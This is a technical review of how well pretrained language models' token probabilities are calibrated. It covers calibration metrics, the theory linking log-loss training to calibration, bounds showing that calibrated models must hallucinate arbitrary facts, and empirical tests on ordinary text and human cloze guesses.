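# Calibration of the token probabilities of pretrained language models

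## What it means for a language model's probabilities to be calibrated

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, for example, it rains on 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance of rain. Similarly, if a language model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the practice of checking weather forecasts for calibration to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920.

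### From text to probabilities

Before text reaches the network, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical vocabulary size in the hundreds of thousands. Several tokens can stand for the same word, so *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) calculates the probability of the word "red" by adding the probabilities of four tokens: "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front.

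For every token *i* in the vocabulary the network computes a score, or logit, $z_i$, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The number *T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution and reduces the top token's probability to 0.51, while lowering it to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and increases that probability to 0.87. Temperature changes how confident the model is but not the order in which it ranks the tokens.

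The software generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the end of the text and running the network again. The probability of a longer string is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns the distribution of a large body of text, which produces a base model. The training loss, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps, which *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes. The model first learns to imitate carefully chosen responses. It then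 learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, often by reinforcement learning.

A base model only continues text, so to get an answer from it, a researcher has to write a text whose natural continuation is the answer. A common prompt gives the question, lists the options as (A), (B), (C) and (D), and ends with "Answer:". The researcher then records the probability the model assigns to each letter. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts solved examples of the same task before it, five of them in a five-shot prompt.

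When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, one token is the whole answer. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because a model can word the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it is then unclear how to get from token probabilities to a confidence in the answer itself.

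### The definition

Call the model's top answer Ŷ, the correct answer *Y*, and the probability the model gives to its top answer, its confidence, P̂. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident where fewer predictions are correct than the confidence implies, and underconfident where more are.

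The probability on the left is taken over a population of questions, so calibration is a property of a model and a question set together. Nakkiran and colleagues include this dependence in their definition. The same model may be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on arithmetic. Overconfidence on one kind of question can also cancel underconfidence on another, so that the model looks calibrated on the mixture but is miscalibrated on each part. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because an answer with confidence 0.7 is either right or wrong, and its confidence is therefore off by 0.3 or 0.7 however good the model is.

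Measuring calibration also requires a standard for correct predictions, such as the token that came next in ordinary text or the answer key for an exam. Lovering and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that a model's probabilities match the chances described in the prompt, as when Tommy draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. A model can be poorly calibrated in this sense and still be calibrated on trivia questions.

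The formula above concerns only the top answer. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes this from two stricter conditions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each option, checked separately, to match how often that option is correct. Multiclass calibration requires the entire list of probabilities to match these frequencies at once. Suppose a model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three options of every question, and the options are correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, respectively. Its top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the model fails both stricter conditions because its probabilities for the second and third options are swapped.

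The calibration of lower-ranked tokens matters little if a program only ever takes the top answer. But a model that writes text draws from the whole distribution, and Liu and colleagues argue that every token's probability then matters. Rare tokens appear too seldom to check separately. In the paper's test set of 5,000 sentences, 71% of the vocabulary appeared ten times or fewer, so Liu and colleagues pool the tokens. For example, they group all probabilities near 0.2, regardless of token, and check whether about a fifth of those tokens came next. They call this "full calibration", which is confusing because "full" is also a common name for the much stronger multiclass condition.

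Answer options can be pooled too. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) pool all the options of a multiple-choice question in their calibration plots but use only the top answers for their summary number. The plots and the number measure different things, and they note that including all the options would have made the number smaller.

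### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, either at fixed intervals (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or with an equal number of predictions in each bin, and plots the share correct in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a histogram of confidences often accompanies it.

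The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average distance between share correct and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *N* the number overall. Take 100 answers that fall into two bins:

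| Answers | Confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, or five percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second, but the ECE measures only the size of each error, not its direction. If all 100 answers are put into a single bin, the two errors nearly cancel. Average confidence is then 0.74, the share right is 0.73, and the ECE falls to 0.01. The ECE therefore depends on the bins as well as the model and, in real studies, on the sample size.

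Four other measures come up often:

- The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end, so that large gaps count for more. In the example it is also 0.05, because both gaps are equal.
- The smoothed ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, which stops the result from jumping when a prediction slips across the edge of a bin.
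- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The example scores 0.178.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5, and the example reaches 0.68.

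### Calibration is neither accuracy nor knowledge

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If an exam has four-option questions on which each letter is correct equally often, a model that gives every option 25% on every question will be right a quarter of the time. Its confidence of 0.25 matches its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it never ranks the correct option above the others.

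Kalai and colleagues observe that a uniform distribution over all strings meets the definition of calibration in their proof "without any knowledge of the language". Real models can look calibrated in a similar way. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers to arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming tasks, the smaller models had got almost everything wrong, so giving nearly every answer a low probability of being correct was enough to make them look calibrated.

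The uniform guesser lacks discrimination, meaning that it doesn't give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. Lane compares two classifiers on a data set split evenly between two classes. One gives every case a 50% probability of belonging to the first class. The other gives half of the cases 80% and the rest 20%, and these probabilities match the actual rates. Both classifiers are calibrated, but only the second is useful for making decisions. It also has the better Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.25.

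It can do so because it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, the calibration term, is the average squared gap between confidence and the share correct. Resolution measures how far the share correct in each group departs from the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share. For the 100 answers in the table, the score is 0.0025 − 0.0216 + 0.1971 = 0.178. Very little of this comes from miscalibration. Most of it comes from the model's 27 wrong answers, which its confidence only partly separates from the correct ones.

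A model can also become poorly calibrated without losing discrimination. Halving every confidence in the table, to 0.45 and 0.25, doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so AUROC stays at 0.68, but ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.36.

A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older image classifier with a deep, newer one on photographs in 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one, because its confidence was higher than its accuracy. Dividing the newer network's scores by a single temperature, fitted on separate data, lowered its ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its top answers. These image networks from 2017 are no guide to how language models behave, but they show that a calibration error means little unless one also knows how accurate the model is and how well its confidence separates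 right answers from wrong ones.

### Why anyone checks

A model's text does not show the probabilities behind it. A date that had a probability of 0.95 looks the same as one that had 0.3. Kalai and colleagues asked a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong.

If a model's probabilities track correctness, anyone who can read them can use them to judge how reliable its answers are. One could estimate the number of errors in a batch of answers without marking them, since 1,000 answers at an average confidence of 0.9 should contain about 100 mistakes. One could also send the doubtful answers to a person. Kadavath and colleagues' larger aim is honesty. A system cannot report its confidence faithfully unless it can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and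 calibrated answers to questions about its own knowledge would be evidence that it can. Base models are an interesting test because they haven't been trained to express doubt.

How useful the information is also depends on discrimination. The uniform guesser has the same confidence in every answer, so a user can't use confidence to select the answers more likely to be right. With the model in the table, discarding the 40 answers at 0.5 raises the share of right answers from 73% to 85%.

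## Why training on next-token prediction should produce calibrated probabilities

Pretraining lowers the log loss without measuring calibration, but the log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Several researchers have tried to work out how much this implies about the calibration of models that are far from perfect.

### Log loss is lowest at the true frequency

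Take a set of questions on which a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, and suppose that only 60% of these answers are right, an example from Nakkiran and colleagues. If we lump all the other answers together, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 when the top answer is right and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 when it is wrong. The average loss is

$$0.6 \times 0.357 + 0.4 \times 1.204 = 0.696$$

If the model gave its top answer 60% instead, the average loss would fall to 0.673, its lowest possible value. At 50% the average loss is 0.693, and at 99% it is 1.848. In general, if the true frequency is *p* and the model gives *q*, the slope of the average loss with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). This is positive when *q* is above *p*, negative when it is below *p*, and zero only when they are equal.

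A loss with this property is called proper. The Brier score is also proper, but some losses that look reasonable are not, such as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. With that loss, the average in the example would be 0.6 − 0.2*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so training would make the model certain of answers that are right 60% of the time.

Miscalibration increases log loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error. In the example, being ten points too confident adds 0.023 to the loss, while being one point too confident adds only 0.0002. Training on log loss therefore pushes strongly against large calibration errors but very weakly against small ones.

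### Why an imperfect model can still be calibrated

A model that gave every next token its true probability would have the lowest possible loss and would also be calibrated. Real models fall well short of this, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a proper loss alone does not guarantee that they are calibrated. Its counterexample uses logistic regression to fit an S-shaped curve to data with two classes. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. Where they overlap, each class is equally likely, so the true probability is 0.5 throughout. But the curve has to rise smoothly, and the best-fitting one reaches about 0.8 at the right-hand edge of the overlap. A model that always gave 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

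Błasiok and co-authors then find that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its expected loss can't be lowered just by relabelling its outputs, for example by replacing every 0.7 with 0.6. That replacement lowers the expected loss if outcomes to which the model gives 0.7 happen 60% of the time, but no replacement for 0.7 does if they happen 70% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model may still be far from the best possible one.

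There is also an approximate version. Let the gap be the largest reduction in log loss that a smooth, limited correction to the model's scores could achieve. For yes/no predictions, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

$$2 \times \text{error}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 4 \times \text{error}$$

where the error is a smoothed measure of miscalibration. If no such correction could save more than 0.0002, for example, the error is at most 0.01.

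Logistic regression fails because it cannot apply the correction. A neural network usually can, since a few extra layers can compute it. If such a simple correction would lower the loss, further training should lead the network to apply it. Błasiok and co-authors offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many modern networks are calibrated.

The same argument must also explain why the image classifier of Guo and colleagues was overconfident. Calibration on new images requires that no correction to the probabilities would lower the loss on *new* images. Developers trained networks of that generation on small data sets until the networks fitted them almost perfectly, so the loss on the training images was a poor predictor of the loss on new ones. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that the two losses are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers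 of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often continue training past that point.

### The rescaling argument

Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to text. They treat a base model as a distribution *p̂* over whole strings and compare it with *p*, the distribution of the training text. Let *A* be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, which they set at 1 divided by the number of possible erroneous strings. Their measure of miscalibration is

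$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

The first term is how often the model writes a string from *A*, and the second is how often such a string occurs in text from the training distribution. Anyone with samples from the model and from the training distribution can estimate δ by counting.

To see why pretraining should make δ small, multiply the model's probability for every string in *A* by a factor *s*. Then divide all the probabilities by $Z = s\,\hat{p}(A) + 1 - \hat{p}(A)$, so that they add up to 1 again. The loss on each string in *A* changes by −ln *s* + ln *Z*, and the loss on every other string by ln *Z*. Since a share *p*(*A*) of the text lies in *A*, the average loss changes by

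$$-p(A)\ln s + \ln Z$$

At *s* = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), which has absolute value δ. If the model gives *A* a probability of 0.7 when its frequency in the text is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so lowering *s* lowers the loss. The best choice is *s* = 0.643, which brings the model's probability down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023, as in the first example. So some rescaling would improve the model whenever δ is not zero. If the network is flexible enough to carry out the rescaling, training should already have done so.

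A small δ is a much weaker property than a small ECE. The ECE covers every level of confidence, while δ depends on a single threshold, and errors on the same side of that threshold can cancel. Suppose *A* consists of two groups of strings, to which the model gives total probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, while the true values are 0.2 and 0.5. The model is off by 0.2 on each group, but δ is zero because both pairs sum to 0.7. δ also concerns how often the model writes certain strings, not how often its top answer to a question is right.

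### From strings to answers

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a result that covers answers at all levels of confidence. They group together all strings that give the same answer, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely group. They then consider adjustments that each assign a number τ between −1 and 1 to every level of confidence, multiply the probability of every string in the top group by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. For the questions with 70% confidence, τ = −0.44 multiplies the top group's probabilities by 0.643, which lowers the confidence to 60% after rescaling.

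The theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its average log loss on the reference answers. Nakkiran and colleagues call such a model locally loss-optimal. The proof again looks at a slope. For a small adjustment, the loss changes in proportion to the average of

$$\tau(c) \times (c - \text{outcome})$$

where *c* is the confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the share of right answers at some level differs from *c*, an adjustment at that level alone will lower the loss. If the model is calibrated, every slope is zero. Because the loss is a convex function of the adjustment, a zero slope means that larger adjustments cannot help either.

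How the strings are grouped is left open, so the theorem also covers multiple-choice questions, where each group may contain a single letter.

### Predicting one's own answer

A language model has to make any such adjustment one token at a time, which adds a further condition. Suppose that one of the questions with 70% confidence asks for the capital of Australia, and that the model's answer can begin in three ways. To lower the total probability of "Canberra" answers to 60%, the model must change the probabilities of the possible first tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues derive that each token's probability must be multiplied by $1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)g$ before rescaling, where *g* is the chance that an answer beginning with that token ends up in the top group.

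| First token | Old probability | Chance of a "Canberra" answer (*g*) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 0.257 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.911 | 0.243 |

The adjustment raises the loss on this question, since Canberra is correct, but it lowers the average loss over all the questions the model answers with 70% confidence.

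To calculate these factors, the model must be able to predict what it will answer before it has written anything, but it does not need to predict which answer is correct. This should be easy for a short factual question, and it is trivial for a single-letter answer, because the first token is the answer. It may be impossible for a long calculation, where the model only arrives at a result by working through the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but see no reason to expect it when they reason first. To test whether a model can predict its own answers, they propose checking whether a small set of additional weights can learn to output the distribution of those answers from the question alone. Their experiments broadly support their prediction about when base models are calibrated.

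This argument combines two theorems with an unproved assumption. The first theorem is that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality. The second is that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities given the values of *g*, which shows that a network could represent the adjustment but not that training would find it. The assumption is that pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would still lower the loss.

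The best theoretical support for that assumption is a theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). If a network is miscalibrated on a group of inputs that a small network of *k* nodes can pick out, attaching the small network to the original would noticeably lower the loss. But the lowest achievable loss cannot keep falling noticeably as networks grow, because it starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0. So for all but a limited number of sizes, the network with the lowest loss must already be nearly calibrated on all such groups. With *k* = 98 and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most 10,000 exceptions. However, the theorem concerns the lowest-loss network of a given size, and Błasiok and colleagues stress that it does not cover the networks that the usual training algorithm finds.

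### Where the argument does not reach

The theory only implies calibration over the whole distribution of text the model was trained on, which contains more than trivia questions. A model could therefore be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, with the errors cancelling out. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that if a model can easily tell the two kinds apart, it can also learn a separate adjustment for each. This is plausible for a benchmark that resembles much of the training text, but less so for one that resembles little of it. If questions of some kind made up a millionth of the training text, a correction that lowered the loss on each by 0.023 would lower the average loss by only 0.000000023, and the model might well not learn it.

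Pretraining also teaches a model to predict what people write, even when it is false. If most texts that raise a question answer it with a myth, a model with a low log loss will give the myth a high probability. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues exempt TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, from their prediction.

The argument also applies only to adjustments that are easy to learn, so it supports calibration of the top answer but not of the entire distribution over answers at once. Calibrating the entire distribution requires a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from a realistic amount of data.

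Long texts present a similar difficulty. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it generates itself. The two should match, but entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger models accumulated this error about as fast as smaller ones. The paper proves that a method for predicting the future entropy of a text would make it possible to reduce the model's entropy without worsening its log loss. This fits the theory rather well, since an adjustment that depends on predicting what the model will write several paragraphs later is not easy to learn.

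The theory covers only training with log loss or another proper loss, so it doesn't imply that a model will stay calibrated after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show worse calibration after post-training than before.

### Why calibrated models make errors on arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated model must produce plausible falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which cannot be worked out from other facts.

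Suppose every training document contains one such fact. Many other true facts will be missing from the training text. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of new documents that contain a missing fact is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training documents. If 200 of 1,000 training documents contain a fact found in no other, about 20% of new documents should contain a missing fact.

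Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, among all statements it generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. Such a model must give a total of roughly 20% or more to statements it has never seen. They assume that the training text offers no clue as to which unseen statements are true, and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. For *n* documents, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

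$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be much higher.

The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know", and uses δ as the measure of miscalibration. Pretraining makes δ small, which makes errors unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The other terms in the bound lower it only slightly here. The term for the 364 wrong dates per person subtracts about half a percentage point, and with 100 million training examples the sampling term subtracts another one and a half.

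These errors need not involve overconfidence. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday could give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Each date would be right about 0.3% of the time, so whichever date the model writes is almost certainly wrong.

A model that only repeated its training documents would avoid such errors, as would one that always answered "I don't know", but both would be badly miscalibrated. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows, under nearly the same assumptions, that the decisive property is the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which the paper calls innovation, rather than calibration itself. A calibrated model has to innovate when many facts are missing from the data, and innovation leads to errors with high probability whether or not the model is calibrated. A miscalibrated model therefore avoids these errors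 only if it stops producing new statements.

Simulation results are consistent with the bound. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the error rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When they deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the error rate halved in some cases.

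The bound does not apply to facts that follow from a rule the model can learn, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, or to facts that usually appear many times in the training text, such as the titles of books. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have other causes, such as a network too small to store every title.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also too strong for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that it leaves almost no probability for discoveries, which are by definition true statements missing from the training data. The paper adds a group of plausible candidates to the theory. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should make one discovery for every falsehood it draws from that group. In experiments on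 materials and gene regulation, models made more discoveries when more facts appeared exactly once in their training data, and this relationship weakened when repeated training made calibration worse.

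## The whole next-token distribution on ordinary text

If the theory is right, base models should be well calibrated on ordinary text, because they are trained to predict it. To test this, a researcher runs a model over text it has not seen, records its probabilities at each position, and compares them with the token that came next.

### The top token

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They drew 100,000 samples from held-out parts of the Pile, the English text collection on which Pythia was trained, picked a random position in each sample and checked whether the model's top token matched the text. The ECE was below 0.1 for all eight models and differed little between the smallest and the largest, although size affects calibration more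 when models answer questions.

They also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through its training. Its ECE dropped early and stayed low while its accuracy kept rising. This fits the argument that a model can be calibrated long before it is close to the best possible model.

An ECE just below 0.1 would mean an average error of almost ten percentage points, but some measured errors are much smaller. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) tested the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, on 2,687 openings of English passages. They estimated the model's probabilities for whole words, rather than tokens, from 1,000 samples per opening. The model's ECE was 0.02 when measured against the word that came next in the passage.

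### Full-ECE

A model could give its top token exactly the right probability and still distribute the rest badly. Averaging an ECE calculated for every token in the vocabulary would reveal this, but most tokens are too rare to check separately. 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in the test sentences of Liu and colleagues. The average also depends heavily on the number of bins. When Liu and colleagues varied that number between 5 and 500 for two GPT-style models, the standard deviation of the average was 41% of its mean for one model and 45% for the other.

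Their alternative, Full-ECE, puts the probabilities of all tokens at all positions into one set of bins:

$$\text{Full-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share that came next}_m - \text{average probability}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of token probabilities in bin *m*, and *N* is the number of positions in the text. Suppose a language has five tokens, and at each of 100 positions the model gives one token 0.6, another 0.25 and the other three 0.05 each. That makes 500 probabilities in three groups:

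| Probability | Number of cases | Came next | Share | Gap | Gap × cases ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 20 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

Full-ECE is 0.10, while ordinary ECE, which uses only the first row, is 0.05. Full-ECE also counts the probability the model should have given the three unlikely tokens. It is much less sensitive to the bins, with a standard deviation of about 8% of its mean in the same test.

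However, the error depends on how we weight the many tiny probabilities. If we divide by the 500 probabilities instead of the 100 positions, the error in the example is 0.02. If we then add 99,995 tokens to the vocabulary that have almost no probability and never occur, the error falls to about 0.000001, although the model is no better. This happens because an average over all probabilities consists almost entirely of correct predictions that some irrelevant token will not come next.

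Dividing by positions, as in the formula above, avoids this problem but can still hide errors among unlikely tokens. With ten equal-width bins, every probability up to 0.1 falls into the lowest bin, which at most positions holds nearly the whole vocabulary. For that bin, the formula compares only the number of times the next token was one of these unlikely tokens with the total probability the model gave them. If tokens given a probability of 0.05 come next more often than predicted and tokens given 0.0001 come next less often, the errors can cancel.

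Liu and colleagues tracked the Full-ECE of Baichuan-2 7B using ten bins and found that it fell throughout training. This is good evidence that the probabilities of the likelier tokens and the total probability of the rest became better calibrated, but weak evidence about individual rare tokens.

### Does the top 90% contain the next token 90% of the time?

Another way to test more than the top token is to look at sets of tokens. Many programs generate text by nucleus sampling, also called top-*p* sampling. They rank the tokens by probability, keep the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold *p*, and draw only from that set. If the model is calibrated and *p* is 0.9, the set should contain the actual next token at least 90% of the time.

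In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested whether the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given threshold contains the right token that often. They used OPT base models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. From 245,923 next-token distributions in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, they calculated the threshold needed for the sets to contain the right token as often as intended. It was always higher than the intended share, which they interpret as overconfidence. The gap was largest where the model seemed most certain, and calibration got moderately worse with model size.

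The method has a bias that weakens this conclusion. At each position it adds up the probabilities from the top token down to the actual next token, *including* that token's own probability, and takes the 90th percentile of these sums. Consider a perfectly calibrated model that always gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The sum is 0.6 in 60% of cases and 1 in the other 40%, so the 90th percentile is 1 and the model would appear overconfident.

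The bias is largest when the model is most certain. If the top token always has a probability of 0.95, no sum can be below 0.95. Larger models tend to make sharper predictions, which could explain at least some of the apparent decline in calibration with size. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the ECE of OPT models improved as they grew. Ravfogel and colleagues also counted directly how often the sets for *p* = 0.9 contained the right token, and the sets missed the 90% target. But their threshold results don't establish that base models are overconfident on ordinary text, or that larger ones are worse.

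### Comparing a model with many people's guesses

All of these tests compare the predicted distribution with the single token that came next. Most contexts occur only once, so nobody can observe how often each word would follow. The cloze task, used by psychologists, is a partial substitute. Many people see the same opening, and each supplies the next word.

Ilia and Aziz used a collection of such guesses with about 40 people per opening. They measured how far the model's distribution *q* was from the distribution of guesses *p* by the total variation distance:

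$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w |p(w) - q(w)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If people say "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%, and the model gives "dog" 40% and "cat" 60%, the distance is 0.2.

The average distance was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, so the far larger model did hardly better. ChatGPT, which has had post-training, was further away at 0.76. Ilia and Aziz also split the people into two halves and found an average distance of 0.42 between them. Much of that must be chance, since each half had only about 20 people. They had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before it matched people as closely as the two halves matched each other.

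GPT-2 did better where the context left little choice, such as when predicting the usual preposition after a verb, and worst where many words would fit. Grouping words by meaning or part of speech gave similar results, so the models' errors were not just a matter of different synonyms.

GPT-2 has an ECE of 0.02, yet its predictions are far from people's guesses. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for this purpose. Another reading is that calibration is a property of averages over many contexts, while the cloze comparison requires the right distribution in each context. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.5 in two contexts, where its true frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25. The model is calibrated, because the word occurs half the time on average, but its distribution is wrong in both contexts.

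This also affects a newer and larger comparison, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026), which tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human responses. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", and the largest model's top candidates included "swarm", "bee" and "colony".

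When 75% of people gave the same word, that model assigned it a probability of only about 0.25 on average. The true shortfall may be larger, because Jacobs and Grobol counted only the probability of each word's first token, which is at least as high as the probability of the whole word. They did find that larger models ranked the human answers better.

The shortfall, which they describe as apparent miscalibration, shows that the model is a long way from the distribution of human guesses. It does not show miscalibration in the usual sense, because they grouped words by how often people gave them, and a calibration test groups words by the model's probability. In the example with the two contexts, the model is calibrated, but looking only at the word with a true frequency of 0.75 would suggest that it gives words too little probability.

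Those guesses are an imperfect standard too. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, point out that most studies collect fewer than 100 responses per context, so the word that actually follows often has a measured frequency of zero. Each person also gives only one answer, which may leave out other words they would have considered plausible.

In one set of experiments, GPT-2's probabilities predicted how long people spent reading a word better than cloze frequencies (how often people guessed the word from its context) did on four of six measures, with no significant difference on the other two. Part of the advantage came from finer resolution, since a model can distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.00001 and a sample of 40 people cannot. Some of the difference between model probabilities and cloze frequencies may therefore come from the coarseness of the cloze frequencies.

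### Rare sequences in a language with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created a language whose true probabilities they knew. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the text it generated as the language. They trained new models on a million sequences of this text, then compared the probabilities these models assigned to 500,000 fresh sequences with the true ones.

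The new models gave the fresh sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sequences. Some shortfall is inevitable on average, because the average difference between the true log probability and the model's equals the model's excess log loss, which is positive for any imperfect model. The informative results are that the error was concentrated in rare sequences and that the missing probability had not gone to the common ones.

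To find out where the probability missing from rare but well-formed text had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sequences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave too much probability to sequences damaged enough to be close to gibberish, so its distribution was spread too widely.

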